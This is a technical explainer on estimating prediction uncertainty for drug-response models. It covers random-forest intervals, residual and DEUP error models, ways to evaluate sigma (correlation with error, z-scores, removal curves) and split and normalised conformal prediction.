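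where $N_{ij}$ is the number of times training case $i$ appears in the resample for tree $j$, and the covariance runs over the trees. Suppose one training tumour had an unusually strong response. If the trees with several copies of it predict much stronger responses for the new patient than the trees without it, the covariance is large, and the prediction depends heavily on that one tumour. Adding the squared covariances over all training cases estimates how much the prediction would vary if someone collected a new training set from the same population and grew the forest again. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) shows that this estimate works for a large class of forests as the training set grows.

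The resulting interval is a confidence interval for the forest's average, but Folie and Hutchinson (2022), in *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Random Forests*, cite six works that used it as a prediction interval. They show on two simple test functions that this interval can greatly underestimate the actual error.

A confidence interval for a random forest's prediction can leave out most of the error. In a simulation in *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation*, Lu and Hardin (2019) grew forests on 200 cases from a standard test function with a noise variance of 1. The mean squared error on new cases was 7.0, of which 5.1 came from bias (the gap between the forest's average prediction and the true mean) and 1 came from noise. The remaining 0.9 or so came from variation between training sets, which is all that a perfect jackknife estimate would capture.

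### Intervals from the outcomes in the leaves

The quantile regression forest, which Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, introduced, keeps every outcome in each leaf, not only the average. For a new patient, a training case gets a weight from each tree: one divided by the number of cases in the leaf if the two share a leaf, and zero otherwise. Averaging over the trees gives the case's overall weight $w_i(x)$. The estimated probability that the patient's outcome is at most $y$ is the total weight of the training cases with outcomes up to $y$:

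$$\hat{F}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \le y\}$$

In the table, each appearance of an outcome has a weight of 0.04. The case with an outcome of 0.5 appears in three leaves, so its total weight is 0.12. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, here from 0.5 to 3.5. The interval's width can vary greatly from case to case. In Meinshausen's ozone data, the forest could predict the next day's level five times as accurately on some days as on others.

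These intervals can be too wide because a leaf may hold cases with different expected outcomes. Those differences increase the spread of outcomes even if the forest's average is close to the right value for the patient. Lu and Hardin tested 95% intervals on the function where bias dominated, this time with 1,000 training cases. The quantile forest's intervals contained 99.2% of the true values and were 36 units wide on average. Intervals based on the forest's own errors contained 96.9% and were 22 units wide on average. On another dataset, the quantile forest's intervals contained only 93.0%.

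A forest's settings also affect its coverage. In *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025), 80% intervals from a quantile forest with default settings averaged 80% coverage, but individual results ranged from 70% to 90%. Tuning the forest for quantiles reduced the standard deviation of coverage from 3.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

### Out-of-bag residuals

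Each tree's resample leaves out about 37% of the cases, called its out-of-bag cases. In a forest of 500 trees, a given case is out-of-bag for about 184, so comparing their average prediction with the measured value is a fair test of the forest on that case. The measured value minus this average is the out-of-bag residual. These residuals give a realistic error for every training case without setting data aside.

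The simplest interval based on these errors has the same width for everyone. With 1,000 training cases, the 90% interval is the forest's prediction plus or minus the 901st smallest absolute residual. Lu and Hardin found that 95% intervals built this way contained between 94.3% and 95.0% of the true values across six simulated datasets and three real ones. But one of the simulated datasets had five groups with noise standard deviations from 1 to 5. The interval was about 15.8 units wide, so it could contain at most 89% of outcomes in the noisiest group, and it was far wider than necessary for the least noisy group.

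Lu and Hardin's own method gives more weight to the residuals of cases that resemble the new patient. They count the trees in which a training case is out of bag and lands in the same leaf as the patient, and divide by the total of these counts over all training cases. The patient's sigma comes from the weighted average of the squared residuals:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x)\,r_i^2$$

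where $v_i(x)$ is the weight of case $i$ and $r_i$ its out-of-bag residual. Suppose three cases share leaves with the patient in six trees, three trees and one tree, and their residuals are 0.2, −1.0 and 1.5. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.55 and a sigma of 0.74. With equal weights, sigma would be 1.05. For a prediction interval, Lu and Hardin add weighted percentiles of the residuals to the forest's prediction, so the interval can extend further on one side than on the other.

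In the five-group dataset, this method reduced the average interval width from 15.8 to 13.9 with 94.5% coverage, and the widths followed the differences between groups. The method did poorly when one input determined the average outcome and another determined the spread of outcomes. Standard trees choose splits that separate high outcomes from low ones, so their leaves mixed cases whose outcomes vary little with cases whose outcomes vary a lot. The problem was not visible in the overall coverage, which was still 95.1%. A gene that makes drug responses more variable without changing their average could cause the same failure.

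Folie and Hutchinson use out-of-bag residuals to rescale the standard deviation of the trees' predictions. They divide each training case's absolute residual by the standard deviation of predictions from the trees that did not train on it, and find the value that 68% of these ratios fall below. Multiplying every tree standard deviation by that value gives sigma. If the value were 9, sigma for the tumour in the table would rise from 0.11 to about 1. In their tests, the rescaled intervals contained close to the intended 68% of outcomes, but on real data a few errors were far larger than expected from their sigmas. As with dropout, a single factor cannot correct the ratios between patients' sigmas.

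Drug screens are a problem for all these methods. The GDSC data that Iversen and colleagues use contain about 316 results per cell line. If a forest resamples individual results, almost every out-of-bag result comes from a cell line that also appears, with other drugs, in the tree's training data. The residuals then measure errors on new combinations of cell lines and drugs already in the training data, and probably understate the error for a new patient. Resampling whole cell lines would avoid this.

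### What the proofs guarantee

Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023), in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*, proved bounds on the coverage of equal-width out-of-bag intervals for the kind of forest that standard software grows. They first showed that leaving out one training case rarely changes a prediction by much, which is why out-of-bag errors resemble errors on new cases. The proof assumes that the training cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population and that extreme outcomes are rare, but it does not assume that the forest's predictions are accurate. The lower bound applies to a slightly widened interval, while the upper bound applies to a slightly narrowed one and also requires that no two errors be equal.

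The guarantee is weak for small samples. With 1,000 training cases, outcomes between −3 and 3, and a 90% interval widened by 0.5 on each side, the formula guarantees only about 40% coverage, even with infinitely many trees. With 292,165 independent cases, it would guarantee 87%, but results that share cell lines and drugs are not independent. Wang and colleagues consider their bounds conservative and cite many experiments in which coverage was close to the stated level. The bounds concern marginal coverage, so they do not rule out the gaps between groups in Lu and Hardin's five-group dataset.

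Meinshausen proved something closer to what a single patient would want. As the training set grows without limit, a quantile forest's estimated distribution approaches the true distribution of outcomes among patients with the same inputs. The proof assumes that:

- each leaf holds more and more cases but a shrinking share of the data;
- every input has a real chance of being used at each split, and no split cuts off only a tiny fraction of the cases;
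- the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the inputs.

Lu and Hardin proved a similar result for prediction errors by also assuming that the forest's predictions converge as the training data grow. Their proof covers a stricter version of the method, which splits the training data into three parts and uses one part each for the predictions, the weights and the errors. They could not prove it for the practical version, although that version did as well or better in their simulations. On the smallest real dataset, splitting the data reduced the coverage of 95% intervals from 94.6% to 90.6%.

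We can infer little from these results about a training set of realistic size. About ten levels of balanced splits are enough to separate 924 cell lines completely, so a leaf can confine only about ten of the 2,089 gene activities to a narrow range. Two tumours in the same leaf may differ greatly in all the others.

### Training a second model on the errors

A residual model can work with any first model, including a neural network. The procedure is:

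1. Train the first model on one set of cases.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of other cases, and record the absolute residuals.
3. Train a second model, usually a forest, to predict those absolute residuals from the same inputs.
4. For a new patient, use the first model for the prediction and the second for the expected size of the error.

The second model outputs an average absolute error, which is smaller than a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, multiplying the output by 1.25 gives the standard deviation.

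A residual model must be trained on errors from cases that the first model did not train on. When a forest with one training case per leaf predicts a case from its own training data, about 63% of the trees return that case's exact outcome, so the error is only about 37% of the out-of-bag residual. A residual model trained on such errors would estimate a sigma for new patients that is little more than a third of the right size. A network that has nearly memorized its training data would produce even smaller errors on that data.

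A model trained on signed rather than absolute residuals cannot measure noise, because positive and negative errors cancel. Alakuş and colleagues train a second forest on signed out-of-bag residuals to estimate how far the first forest tends to be too high or too low. They add this estimate to the prediction and build an interval from the remaining errors of similar cases. This kind of correction can also add noise. In Lu and Hardin's tests, one reduced the mean squared error from 7.0 to 4.0 on the function where bias dominated, but raised it from 1.06 to 1.17 when the outcomes were pure noise.

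Residual models need a lot of data because each held-out case provides only one error, which is a poor guide to how large errors usually are. If sigma is 1 and errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is 0.80, but individual absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.60 around it. Estimating the average to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 57 held-out cases of the same kind of tumour, and 5% takes about 228. Held-out cases also can't be used to train the first model. Nolte and colleagues pointed out this trade-off when the intervals from a residual forest in their drug-response study contained too few of the true values. Out-of-bag or cross-validated predictions ease the trade-off because every case can both help train the first model and provide a held-out error.

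More data of the same kind would not help with unfamiliar patients. If the held-out cases include no sarcomas, a residual forest gives a sarcoma the average error of the tumours that share its leaves. That average may be small even if the first model fails badly on sarcomas.

### DEUP and later work

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, turned error prediction into a general method for estimating epistemic uncertainty. DEUP stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. If the first model's prediction is $f(x)$ and the true average outcome is $\mu(x)$, the expected squared error has two parts:

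$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

A second model can be trained on held-out errors to predict the first model's expected squared error. Subtracting an estimate of the noise leaves the squared distance between the prediction and the true average, which Lahlou and colleagues take as the epistemic uncertainty. Unlike the variance across trees or dropout samples, this quantity includes the first model's bias. The noise estimate can come from repeated laboratory measurements of the same case. Without a noise estimate, the second model's output describes total uncertainty.

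To help the error predictor deal with unfamiliar cases, Lahlou and colleagues gave it extra inputs, such as how common similar cases were in the training data and how much a separate model's predictions varied. They also created unfamiliar cases by repeatedly training the first model on eight of ten image classes and recording its errors on the other two. They then tested the error predictor on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the ten classes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.35 when the error predictor used only the image, and 0.43 when it used the extra inputs instead. A medical version could hold out whole tumour types, though it would still depend on those types resembling the unfamiliar ones that appear later.

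The DEUP drug experiment used 1,385 pairs of drugs tested on one prostate cancer cell line. A network predicted each pair's combined effect from the drugs' chemical structures and their effects on gene activity. DEUP's error predictor was a second output of the same network, trained on the half of the training data that the main output did not use. On test pairs, averaged over three runs, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and absolute error was 0.47 for DEUP, 0.30 for a group of three networks and 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout. However, dropout used only three passes per pair, so its sigma is typically off by about half even as an estimate of how much the network's predictions vary under dropout.

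DEUP's sigmas were still much too small. Its 68% intervals contained 36.1% of the true values, compared with 11.4% for dropout. If the errors followed a bell curve, DEUP's sigmas were about half the right size and dropout's were about a seventh of it. Every test pair involved the same cell line, so the experiment provides no evidence about new patients.

*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) describes a more recent method that obtains local errors without a second model. The method finds the training cases that most influence the forest's prediction for a new case and builds the interval from those cases' out-of-bag residuals. In tests on 35 datasets, about 200 of these neighbours were generally enough for the right coverage, and the intervals were usually narrower than those based on all the residuals. Using fewer neighbours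 makes the interval more specific to the patient but risks too little coverage. For classification, the method computes a trust score, the weighted share of similar training cases that the forest classified correctly when they were out of bag. Neither the interval nor the trust score solves the problem of unfamiliar patients, because every patient has 200 nearest training cases, however dissimilar those cases are.

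### Variance from the leaves of a deep regression forest

Nolte and colleagues compared dropout and a residual forest with a deep regression forest, a neural network whose last three layers they replaced with 15 trees. At each split, these trees assign a probability to each direction rather than sending a tumour left or right. The network computes these probabilities from the inputs. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability $P_\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$. Each leaf has a bell curve with its own mean $\mu_\ell$ and variance $\sigma^2_\ell$. Training alternates between adjusting these means and variances and adjusting the network's weights.

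A tree's prediction is the average of the leaf means, weighted by these probabilities. Its variance is that of the whole mixture of bell curves:

$$\sigma^2_T(x) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\big(\sigma^2_\ell+\mu^2_\ell\big) - \Big(\sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\,\mu_\ell\Big)^2$$

Suppose a tumour has a 70% chance of reaching a leaf with mean 1 and a 30% chance of reaching one with mean 3, and both leaves have a variance of 0.25. The tree's prediction is 1.6 and its variance is 1.09, of which 0.25 is scatter within the leaves and 0.84 comes from not knowing which leaf the tumour reaches. Nolte and colleagues average this variance over the trees. A second version also adds the standard deviation of the trees' predictions to the resulting sigma.

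The last part of the formula in their paper squares each leaf's term separately, which would give 2.35 in this example. This may be a misprint. If their software used that formula, sigma would tend to grow with the predicted response, whether or not the prediction was uncertain.

This variance includes the scatter within leaves, which ordinary tree variance omits, so it should be closer to the size of real errors. But it may not rank patients any better. Rhodes and colleagues note that an earlier measure for ordinary forests, based on how many high-variance leaves a case reaches, rarely improved on the spread of the trees. The leaf variances come from the training cases, so they will be too small if the network overfits. Nolte and colleagues therefore used held-out cases to set the final width of the intervals.

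## What does a correlation between uncertainty and error show?

A common way to check an uncertainty estimate is to correlate sigma with the absolute residual across test patients. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation replaces each sigma and each error with its rank, so the relationship doesn't have to be linear and a few huge errors have less influence. Both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means that larger sigmas don't tend to go with larger errors.

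Correlating uncertainty with error is easy and gives a single number. It also works for scores not in the units of the prediction, such as the distance between a tumour and its nearest training cases. It seems to suit a laboratory that only needs to choose which predictions to re-test.

The result is hard to interpret, though. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) report that chemists have drawn opposite conclusions from similar values. Tynes and colleagues found Spearman correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and called their uncertainty a useful proxy for error. Greenman and colleagues found 0.52 and warned that ranking predictions by uncertainty may be a poor way to rank them by error.

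### Why a perfect sigma does not score 1

Sigma describes the range of errors that could occur for a patient, but each patient has only one error. Suppose errors follow a bell curve around zero and sigma is exactly right. A patient with a sigma of 2 still has a 20% chance of an error smaller than 0.5 in either direction, and a 30% chance of a smaller error than a patient with a sigma of 1. If the sigmas are 1 and 1.1, the patient with the higher sigma has a 47% chance of having the smaller error, close to the 50% expected if the sigmas were equal.

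The highest possible Pearson correlation follows from the same assumptions. Write each error as $e = \sigma z$, where $z$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of $\sigma$. The average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798. Let $\mu$ be the mean of sigma across patients and $c$ its standard deviation divided by its mean. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma,|e|) = 0.798\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma) = 0.798\,c^2\mu^2$$

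$$\mathrm{Var}(|e|) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] - 0.798^2\mu^2 = \mu^2\,(c^2 + 0.363)$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r = \frac{0.798\,c}{\sqrt{c^2+0.363}}$$

If sigma typically varies by 30% around its mean ($c = 0.3$), a perfect sigma has a correlation of 0.36 with the absolute error. The correlation is 0.51 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.68 for $c = 1$, and it approaches 0.80 as $c$ grows. No other uncertainty computed from the same inputs can have a higher correlation on average, because the true sigma is proportional to the expected absolute error.

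Simulations give similar results for rank correlation. Rasmussen and colleagues drew errors from normal distributions whose standard deviations were known exactly. When the standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which they consider realistic for chemical data, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error was only 0.31. Over a much wider range, it was 0.55.

Weather forecasters found this limit much earlier. They run an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results as their uncertainty estimate. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, cite a 1993 derivation by Houtekamer with the same upper limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For the variation in spread that they consider typical of real forecasts, the formula above gives a maximum correlation of 0.36 to 0.53.

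The maximum correlation also depends on how researchers measure uncertainty and error. Hopson, Weiss and Webster show in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill* that correlating the variance with the squared error, instead of sigma with the absolute error, lowers the maximum from 0.80 to 0.58. Two papers can therefore report different Pearson correlations for the same predictions and uncertainties.

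### The choice of test patients

The value of $c$ depends on which patients are in the test set. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) made the same point about weather in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, arguing that the correlation should be higher in places where the spread varies more from day to day. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* says that perhaps the most serious flaw of the correlation is that it cannot separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the properties of the system being forecast.

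Rasmussen and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They trained one network on a simple curve with constant noise, using inputs between −4 and 4. On test cases from the same range, the Spearman correlation was 0.05. On test cases between −6 and 6, a third of which lay outside the training range, it was 0.65. Both tests used the same network and the same method of calculating sigma. In the first test, nearly all cases were equally hard to predict, so even a perfect sigma could have produced only a weak correlation.

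A hospital could raise the correlation in the same way by adding a few unfamiliar tumour types to its test set. This would fairly test whether sigma separates unfamiliar tumours from familiar ones, but not whether it can rank the familiar tumours, which may be most of the hospital's cases.

### Simulated reference values

Since 1 is not a realistic target, Rasmussen and colleagues calculate what the correlation should be if the stated sigmas are right:

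1. Keep the sigma that the method gave each test case.
2. Draw an artificial error for each case from a bell curve with that standard deviation.
3. Calculate the correlation between the sigmas and the artificial absolute errors.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the average.

They applied this to nine random forests that predict logP, a measure of how strongly a molecule prefers oil to water. The forests were trained on 100 to 150,000 molecules, and sigma was the standard deviation of the trees' predictions. For the smallest forest, the Spearman correlation on 5,000 test molecules was 0.11, compared with a reference of 0.19. The other eight also fell short, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.14 against references of 0.18 to 0.21. The sigmas varied too much, since the typical error rose by only 0.55 to 0.69 when sigma rose by 1.

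The correlation can exceed the reference, because the reference is calculated from the stated sigmas and not the true ones. In a neural network where sigma came from the distance to similar training molecules, the correlation was 0.23 but the reference was only 0.13, because the sigmas varied too little. After Rasmussen and colleagues refitted the conversion from distance to sigma, the correlation was still 0.23, but the reference rose to 0.24. A gap in either direction is therefore a sign that the sigmas are wrong.

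Weather forecasters calculate a similar reference by treating one forecast from the ensemble as if it were the true outcome. For rainfall over the Brahmaputra basin, Hopson and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, and references of 0.49 to 0.68. Two of the correlations were close, at 0.33 and 0.36, but the first was 49% of its reference of 0.68, while the second was 73% of its reference of 0.49.

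Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, objects that the reference depends on the assumed shape of the errors. The 0.798 in the formula is specific to the bell curve. For any other shape, let $m$ be the average absolute error when sigma is 1:

$$r = \frac{m\,c}{\sqrt{c^2+1-m^2}}$$

Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom produces extreme errors more often than a bell curve does, and its $m$ is 0.75. With $c = 0.5$, this lowers the maximum correlation from 0.51 to 0.45. Both $m$ and the maximum correlation would be 1 only if every error were exactly plus or minus sigma.

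Pernot examined nine published sets of chemistry and materials predictions and found that the errors, divided by their sigmas, clearly departed from a bell curve in at least seven. He concludes that the correlation alone should not be used to validate an uncertainty estimate or to compare estimates. He argues that when the shape of the errors is unknown, one can only check that the correlation is positive.

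Pernot's own results seem to support a slightly less strict conclusion. Replacing the bell curve with the t distribution lowered the Spearman references by only 0.01 to 0.02, in one case from 0.40 to 0.38. In all nine sets, both distributions gave the same verdict on whether the correlation matched its reference, although Pernot attributes this agreement to chance. The shape of the errors alone could therefore explain a gap of 0.02 between a correlation and its reference, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.08 in the smallest logP forest.

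### How a poor sigma can score well

Neither correlation depends on the scale of sigma. The simulated reference doesn't either, because multiplying every sigma by ten also makes the artificial errors ten times as large. A method can therefore match its reference exactly and still give prediction intervals ten times too wide or too narrow.

A method can also score well by assigning larger sigmas to larger predictions. Suppose half of a test set received drug A, with a predicted response of 1 and a true sigma of 1, and the other half received drug B, with a predicted response of 2 and a true sigma of 2. A method that sets sigma to a tenth of the predicted response has a correlation of 0.39, the highest possible for these patients. But its sigmas are ten times too small and are identical for everyone on the same drug. They also rank the patients no better than the predictions alone would.

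This happens with real forecasts. Hopson and colleagues built a simple error model in which the uncertainty depended only on the amount of rain predicted. Relative to its reference, this model's uncertainty correlated more strongly with error than the spread of the full weather ensemble did. Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty could correlate positively with error for the same reason, since its sigma can grow with the size of the output.

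A useful control is to correlate the errors with the prediction itself, or with each drug's average error in the training data. If a method's sigma correlates with the errors no more strongly than these do, the extra computation has not improved the ranking. Calculating the correlation separately for each drug also helps, because differences between drugs then cannot produce it.

### Tests of the size of sigma

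Other tests use the size of sigma as well as how it ranks the patients. In the last example, half the patients had a true sigma of 1 (the easy cases) and half had a true sigma of 2 (the difficult ones). The table compares four possible uncertainty estimates for them. A z-score is the error divided by the estimated sigma, and its square should average 1. RMSE is the root mean squared error, which is 1.58 across all the patients.

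| Stated sigma | Pearson correlation | Average squared z-score | RMSE after removing the half with the largest sigmas | Average squared z-score, easy / difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sigma | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Ten times the true sigma | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 1.58 for everyone | undefined | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
| True sigmas, shuffled at random | 0 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 0.6 / 2.5 |

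(Where all sigmas are equal, the half to remove is random.)

The average squared z-score shows whether the sigmas have the wrong overall scale, and its target is 1 whatever the shape of the errors. But a constant sigma can score as well as the true sigmas, because it is too large for easy patients and too small for difficult ones, and the two effects cancel out in the average. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, shows this with 5,000 artificial cases. Doubling every sigma reduced the variance of the z-scores to 0.26, and shuffling the sigmas raised it to 53.8. Replacing them with random values close to a typical sigma gave 1.02, almost exactly the target, although these values contained no information about any particular case.

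The miscalibration area compares the whole distribution of z-scores with a bell curve, in which about 68% of errors should be smaller than one sigma and 95% smaller than two. It is the area between the diagonal and a plot of the observed shares against the expected ones. Here too, sigmas that are too small can offset sigmas that are too large. Rasmussen and colleagues made the errors 25% too large for cases with small sigmas and 20% too small for cases with large ones. Each half had an area of 0.07, but the area for both halves combined was close to zero. Seven of the nine logP forests showed the same effect, with areas of 0.01 or less even though their small sigmas were too small and their large ones too large.

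Calculating this area also requires assuming that errors follow a bell curve. For a network that predicts how easily metal compounds lose an electron, the area was 0.07, among the worst values in the study, while the variance of the z-scores was 1.03, close to its target. The average size of sigma was about right, but the errors did not follow a bell curve.

Weather forecasters have a similar problem. They often check whether the average spread of an ensemble of forecasts matches its average error. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) argue in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that forecasting centres treat a match as proof of reliability, when it is necessary but not sufficient.

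The log-likelihood, the score used in Gal and Ghahramani's benchmark, depends on accuracy as well as uncertainty. As the training set for the logP forests grew, the average log-likelihood improved from −1.73 to −1.11, but the correlation between sigma and error hardly changed, so most of the improvement probably came from better predictions. The score is more informative for comparing two sets of sigmas for the same predictions, because the errors are then identical.

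### Comparing errors within groups

Errors cancel less easily when researchers group patients by sigma and compare each group's RMSE with its stated sigma. If the sigmas are right, patients with a stated sigma near 1 have an RMSE near 1, and those with a stated sigma near 2 have an RMSE near 2. In the shuffled example, both groups would have an RMSE of 1.58. Levi and colleagues proposed this test, and Rasmussen and colleagues recommend it over the correlation, the miscalibration area and the likelihood. It also shows which sigmas are wrong. In the network for metal compounds, small sigmas were about right and large ones were far too large, so a laboratory looking for its safest predictions could still have used the network.

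The groups need to be large. Even with a perfect sigma and bell-shaped errors, the RMSE of 250 patients differs from the stated value by about 4% on average, and the RMSE of 10 patients differs by about 18%. A study of 100 patients is therefore too small to check sigma precisely in ten groups. But large groups can hide small clusters of unusual cases. In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, Pernot (2022) found a cluster in a materials dataset with sigmas of about 0.01 and errors below 0.00000001. The cluster was visible when the data were split into 30 groups, but not 20.

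Sorting by sigma also cannot separate patients who share a sigma but have errors of different sizes. In the example, a constant sigma of 1.58 puts everyone in one group whose RMSE is also 1.58, a perfect match. The problem appears only in the last column of the table, which groups patients by how hard they are to predict. Pernot uses "consistency" for agreement between sigma and error at each level of sigma, and "adaptivity" for agreement across the range of inputs. He warns that an estimate can do well on grouped errors, miscalibration and removal curves (described next) and still be unreliable for individual predictions, because none of these tests uses the inputs.

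Checking adaptivity for drug response would mean calculating the average squared z-score separately for each drug, tumour type and laboratory, and each extra division leaves fewer cases per group.

### Removing the most uncertain cases

A removal curve shows how the error of the remaining predictions changes as a laboratory sets aside more and more of the predictions with the largest sigmas. The curve should fall steadily if larger sigmas tend to accompany larger errors. If sigma contains no information about error, removal is effectively random and the curve stays flat.

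Researchers often compare the curve with an ideal one, called the oracle, made by removing the patients with the largest actual errors first. No method can reach the oracle, because the random part of each error can't be known in advance. In the example, removing half of the patients at random leaves an RMSE of 1.58, removing the half with the highest true sigma leaves 1.00, and removing the half with the largest errors leaves 0.51. A researcher who took the oracle as the target would conclude that the true sigma achieves only about half of the possible improvement.

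*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the comparison as the area between the removal curve and the oracle, relative to the average absolute error. The paper recommends this area over the Spearman correlation, but it has a similar weakness, because a perfect uncertainty estimate has no fixed score. The true sigma scored 0.59 on data with constant noise and 0.23 on data with varying noise.

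They argue against the Spearman correlation partly because it was close to zero (0.03) even for the true sigma on the data with varying noise. That value is probably a calculation error. The formula gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.50 for that dataset, and the better removal score suggests that the true sigma did sort the errors there.

*n-MeRCI* (Moukari, Simon and colleagues, 2019) proposes a score that is 0 for the oracle and 1 for a constant sigma. It multiplies all the sigmas by one factor, chosen so that a set share of the errors (usually 95%) are smaller than their sigmas, then measures the average size of the scaled sigmas. On a small artificial dataset, Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.90, barely better than a constant sigma, while networks trained on different subsets of the data scored 0.22. A score of 0 is unrealistic here too, because even the true sigmas would score about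 0.70 for a group of patients split equally between true sigmas of 0.5 and 1.5.

Pernot replaces the oracle with a simulated removal curve, using artificial errors drawn from the stated sigmas. Multiplying every sigma by ten would make this reference curve ten times as high without moving the actual curve, so comparing the two can reveal a wrong scale. If the curves use RMSE instead of the average absolute error, the average reference does not depend on the assumed shape of the errors, which is a clear advantage over the simulated correlation. For a random forest that predicts a materials property, the actual curve lay below the reference because the sigmas were about 1.4 times too large. Dividing the sigmas by 1.4 brought the two curves into agreement.

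A removal curve is also easier to use than a correlation. If a laboratory can re-test 10% of its predictions, the curve shows the error that would remain in the other 90%. Like the correlation, though, the curve describes the test patients as a whole, so it can fall steadily even if sigma fails for one tumour type.

### What the correlation is still good for

A clearly positive correlation is evidence that sigma contains some information about the size of errors. The correlation is estimated more precisely with more patients. An observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47 with 100 independent patients, and about 0.24 to 0.36 with 1,000. The results of a drug screen are not independent, so the interval is wider than it would be for the same number of independent results.

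The correlation can also help in choosing between two sigmas for the same predictions, if the purpose is to rank errors. Rasmussen and colleagues calculated sigma in two ways for one logP network and found Spearman correlations of 0.17 and 0.23. The second sigma ranked the errors better, but before refitting it estimated their size less accurately.

Correlations that look weak can still be useful. Lahlou and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.47 for drug pairs. With bell-shaped errors, a correlation that high is possible only if the standard deviation of the true sigmas is at least 44% of their mean. In the logP forest with 150,000 training molecules, the correlation was only 0.14, but the typical error in the group with the largest sigmas was almost twice that in the group with the smallest.

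Even a correlation near zero does not prove that sigma is useless. If every patient is equally hard to predict, the right sigma is the same for everyone and cannot rank patients by expected error. Sigma may also be informative only at the extremes, where Whitaker and Loughe expect it to be most useful. In a logP network trained on 10,000 molecules, the correlation was −0.04, but the molecules with the very largest sigmas were still more likely to have large errors. A laboratory with the budget to re-test only those molecules would have benefited from sigma, but would have discarded it if it had looked only at the correlation.

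## Can a prediction interval be guaranteed for one patient?

Conformal prediction can turn any uncertainty estimate, even a useless one, into prediction intervals that contain the true value for at least 90% of new patients, if those patients resemble the cases used to set the interval widths. That 90% is an average over patients, and without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient and still give useful intervals. Guarantees are possible for groups of patients defined in advance.

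### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs calibration cases that played no part in training the model. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Predict the outcome of each calibration case and record the absolute residual.
2. Sort the 99 absolute residuals from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.4.
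4. For each new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 1.4. A predicted response of 2.0 gives an interval from 0.6 to 3.4.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains the guarantee in terms of ranks. The new patient's absolute residual is ranked together with those of the 99 calibration cases. If the new patient comes from the same population as those cases, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true value if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance. (Ties can only raise the coverage.) The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. It therefore holds even if the model is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve.

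For a 90% interval with n calibration cases, the position in the sorted list of residuals is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With eight cases, the position is nine, but the list has only eight residuals, so the interval has to be infinitely long. A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn, although it has only one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to calculate how much coverage varies between sets. With 99 calibration cases, about one set in 20 produces intervals that cover fewer than 85% of future patients. With 999 cases, that threshold rises to about 88%.

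### Dividing each error by sigma

Split conformal prediction gives every patient the same interval width. The normalised version divides each calibration case's absolute residual by its sigma to get a score, and multiplies by sigma again for the new patient:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{\sigma_i} \qquad\qquad C(x) = \hat{y}(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $q$ is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If $q$ is 2.5, a patient with a sigma of 0.4 gets an interval of ±1.0, and a patient with a sigma of 1.2 gets ±3.0. Some researchers add a small constant to every sigma, because a sigma close to zero would produce a very large score.

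Normalising corrects the overall scale of sigma automatically. If every sigma is ten times too small, every score is ten times too large, and so is $q$. The two errors cancel, so the intervals are the same as with the right scale. Normalising does not change the ratios between patients' sigmas.

The rank argument works for scores as well as residuals. Once the model and the rule for calculating sigma are fixed, each case's score depends only on that case's own data, so the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Marginal coverage is therefore at least 90% whether sigma comes from dropout, a random forest or a number unrelated to the prediction's error.

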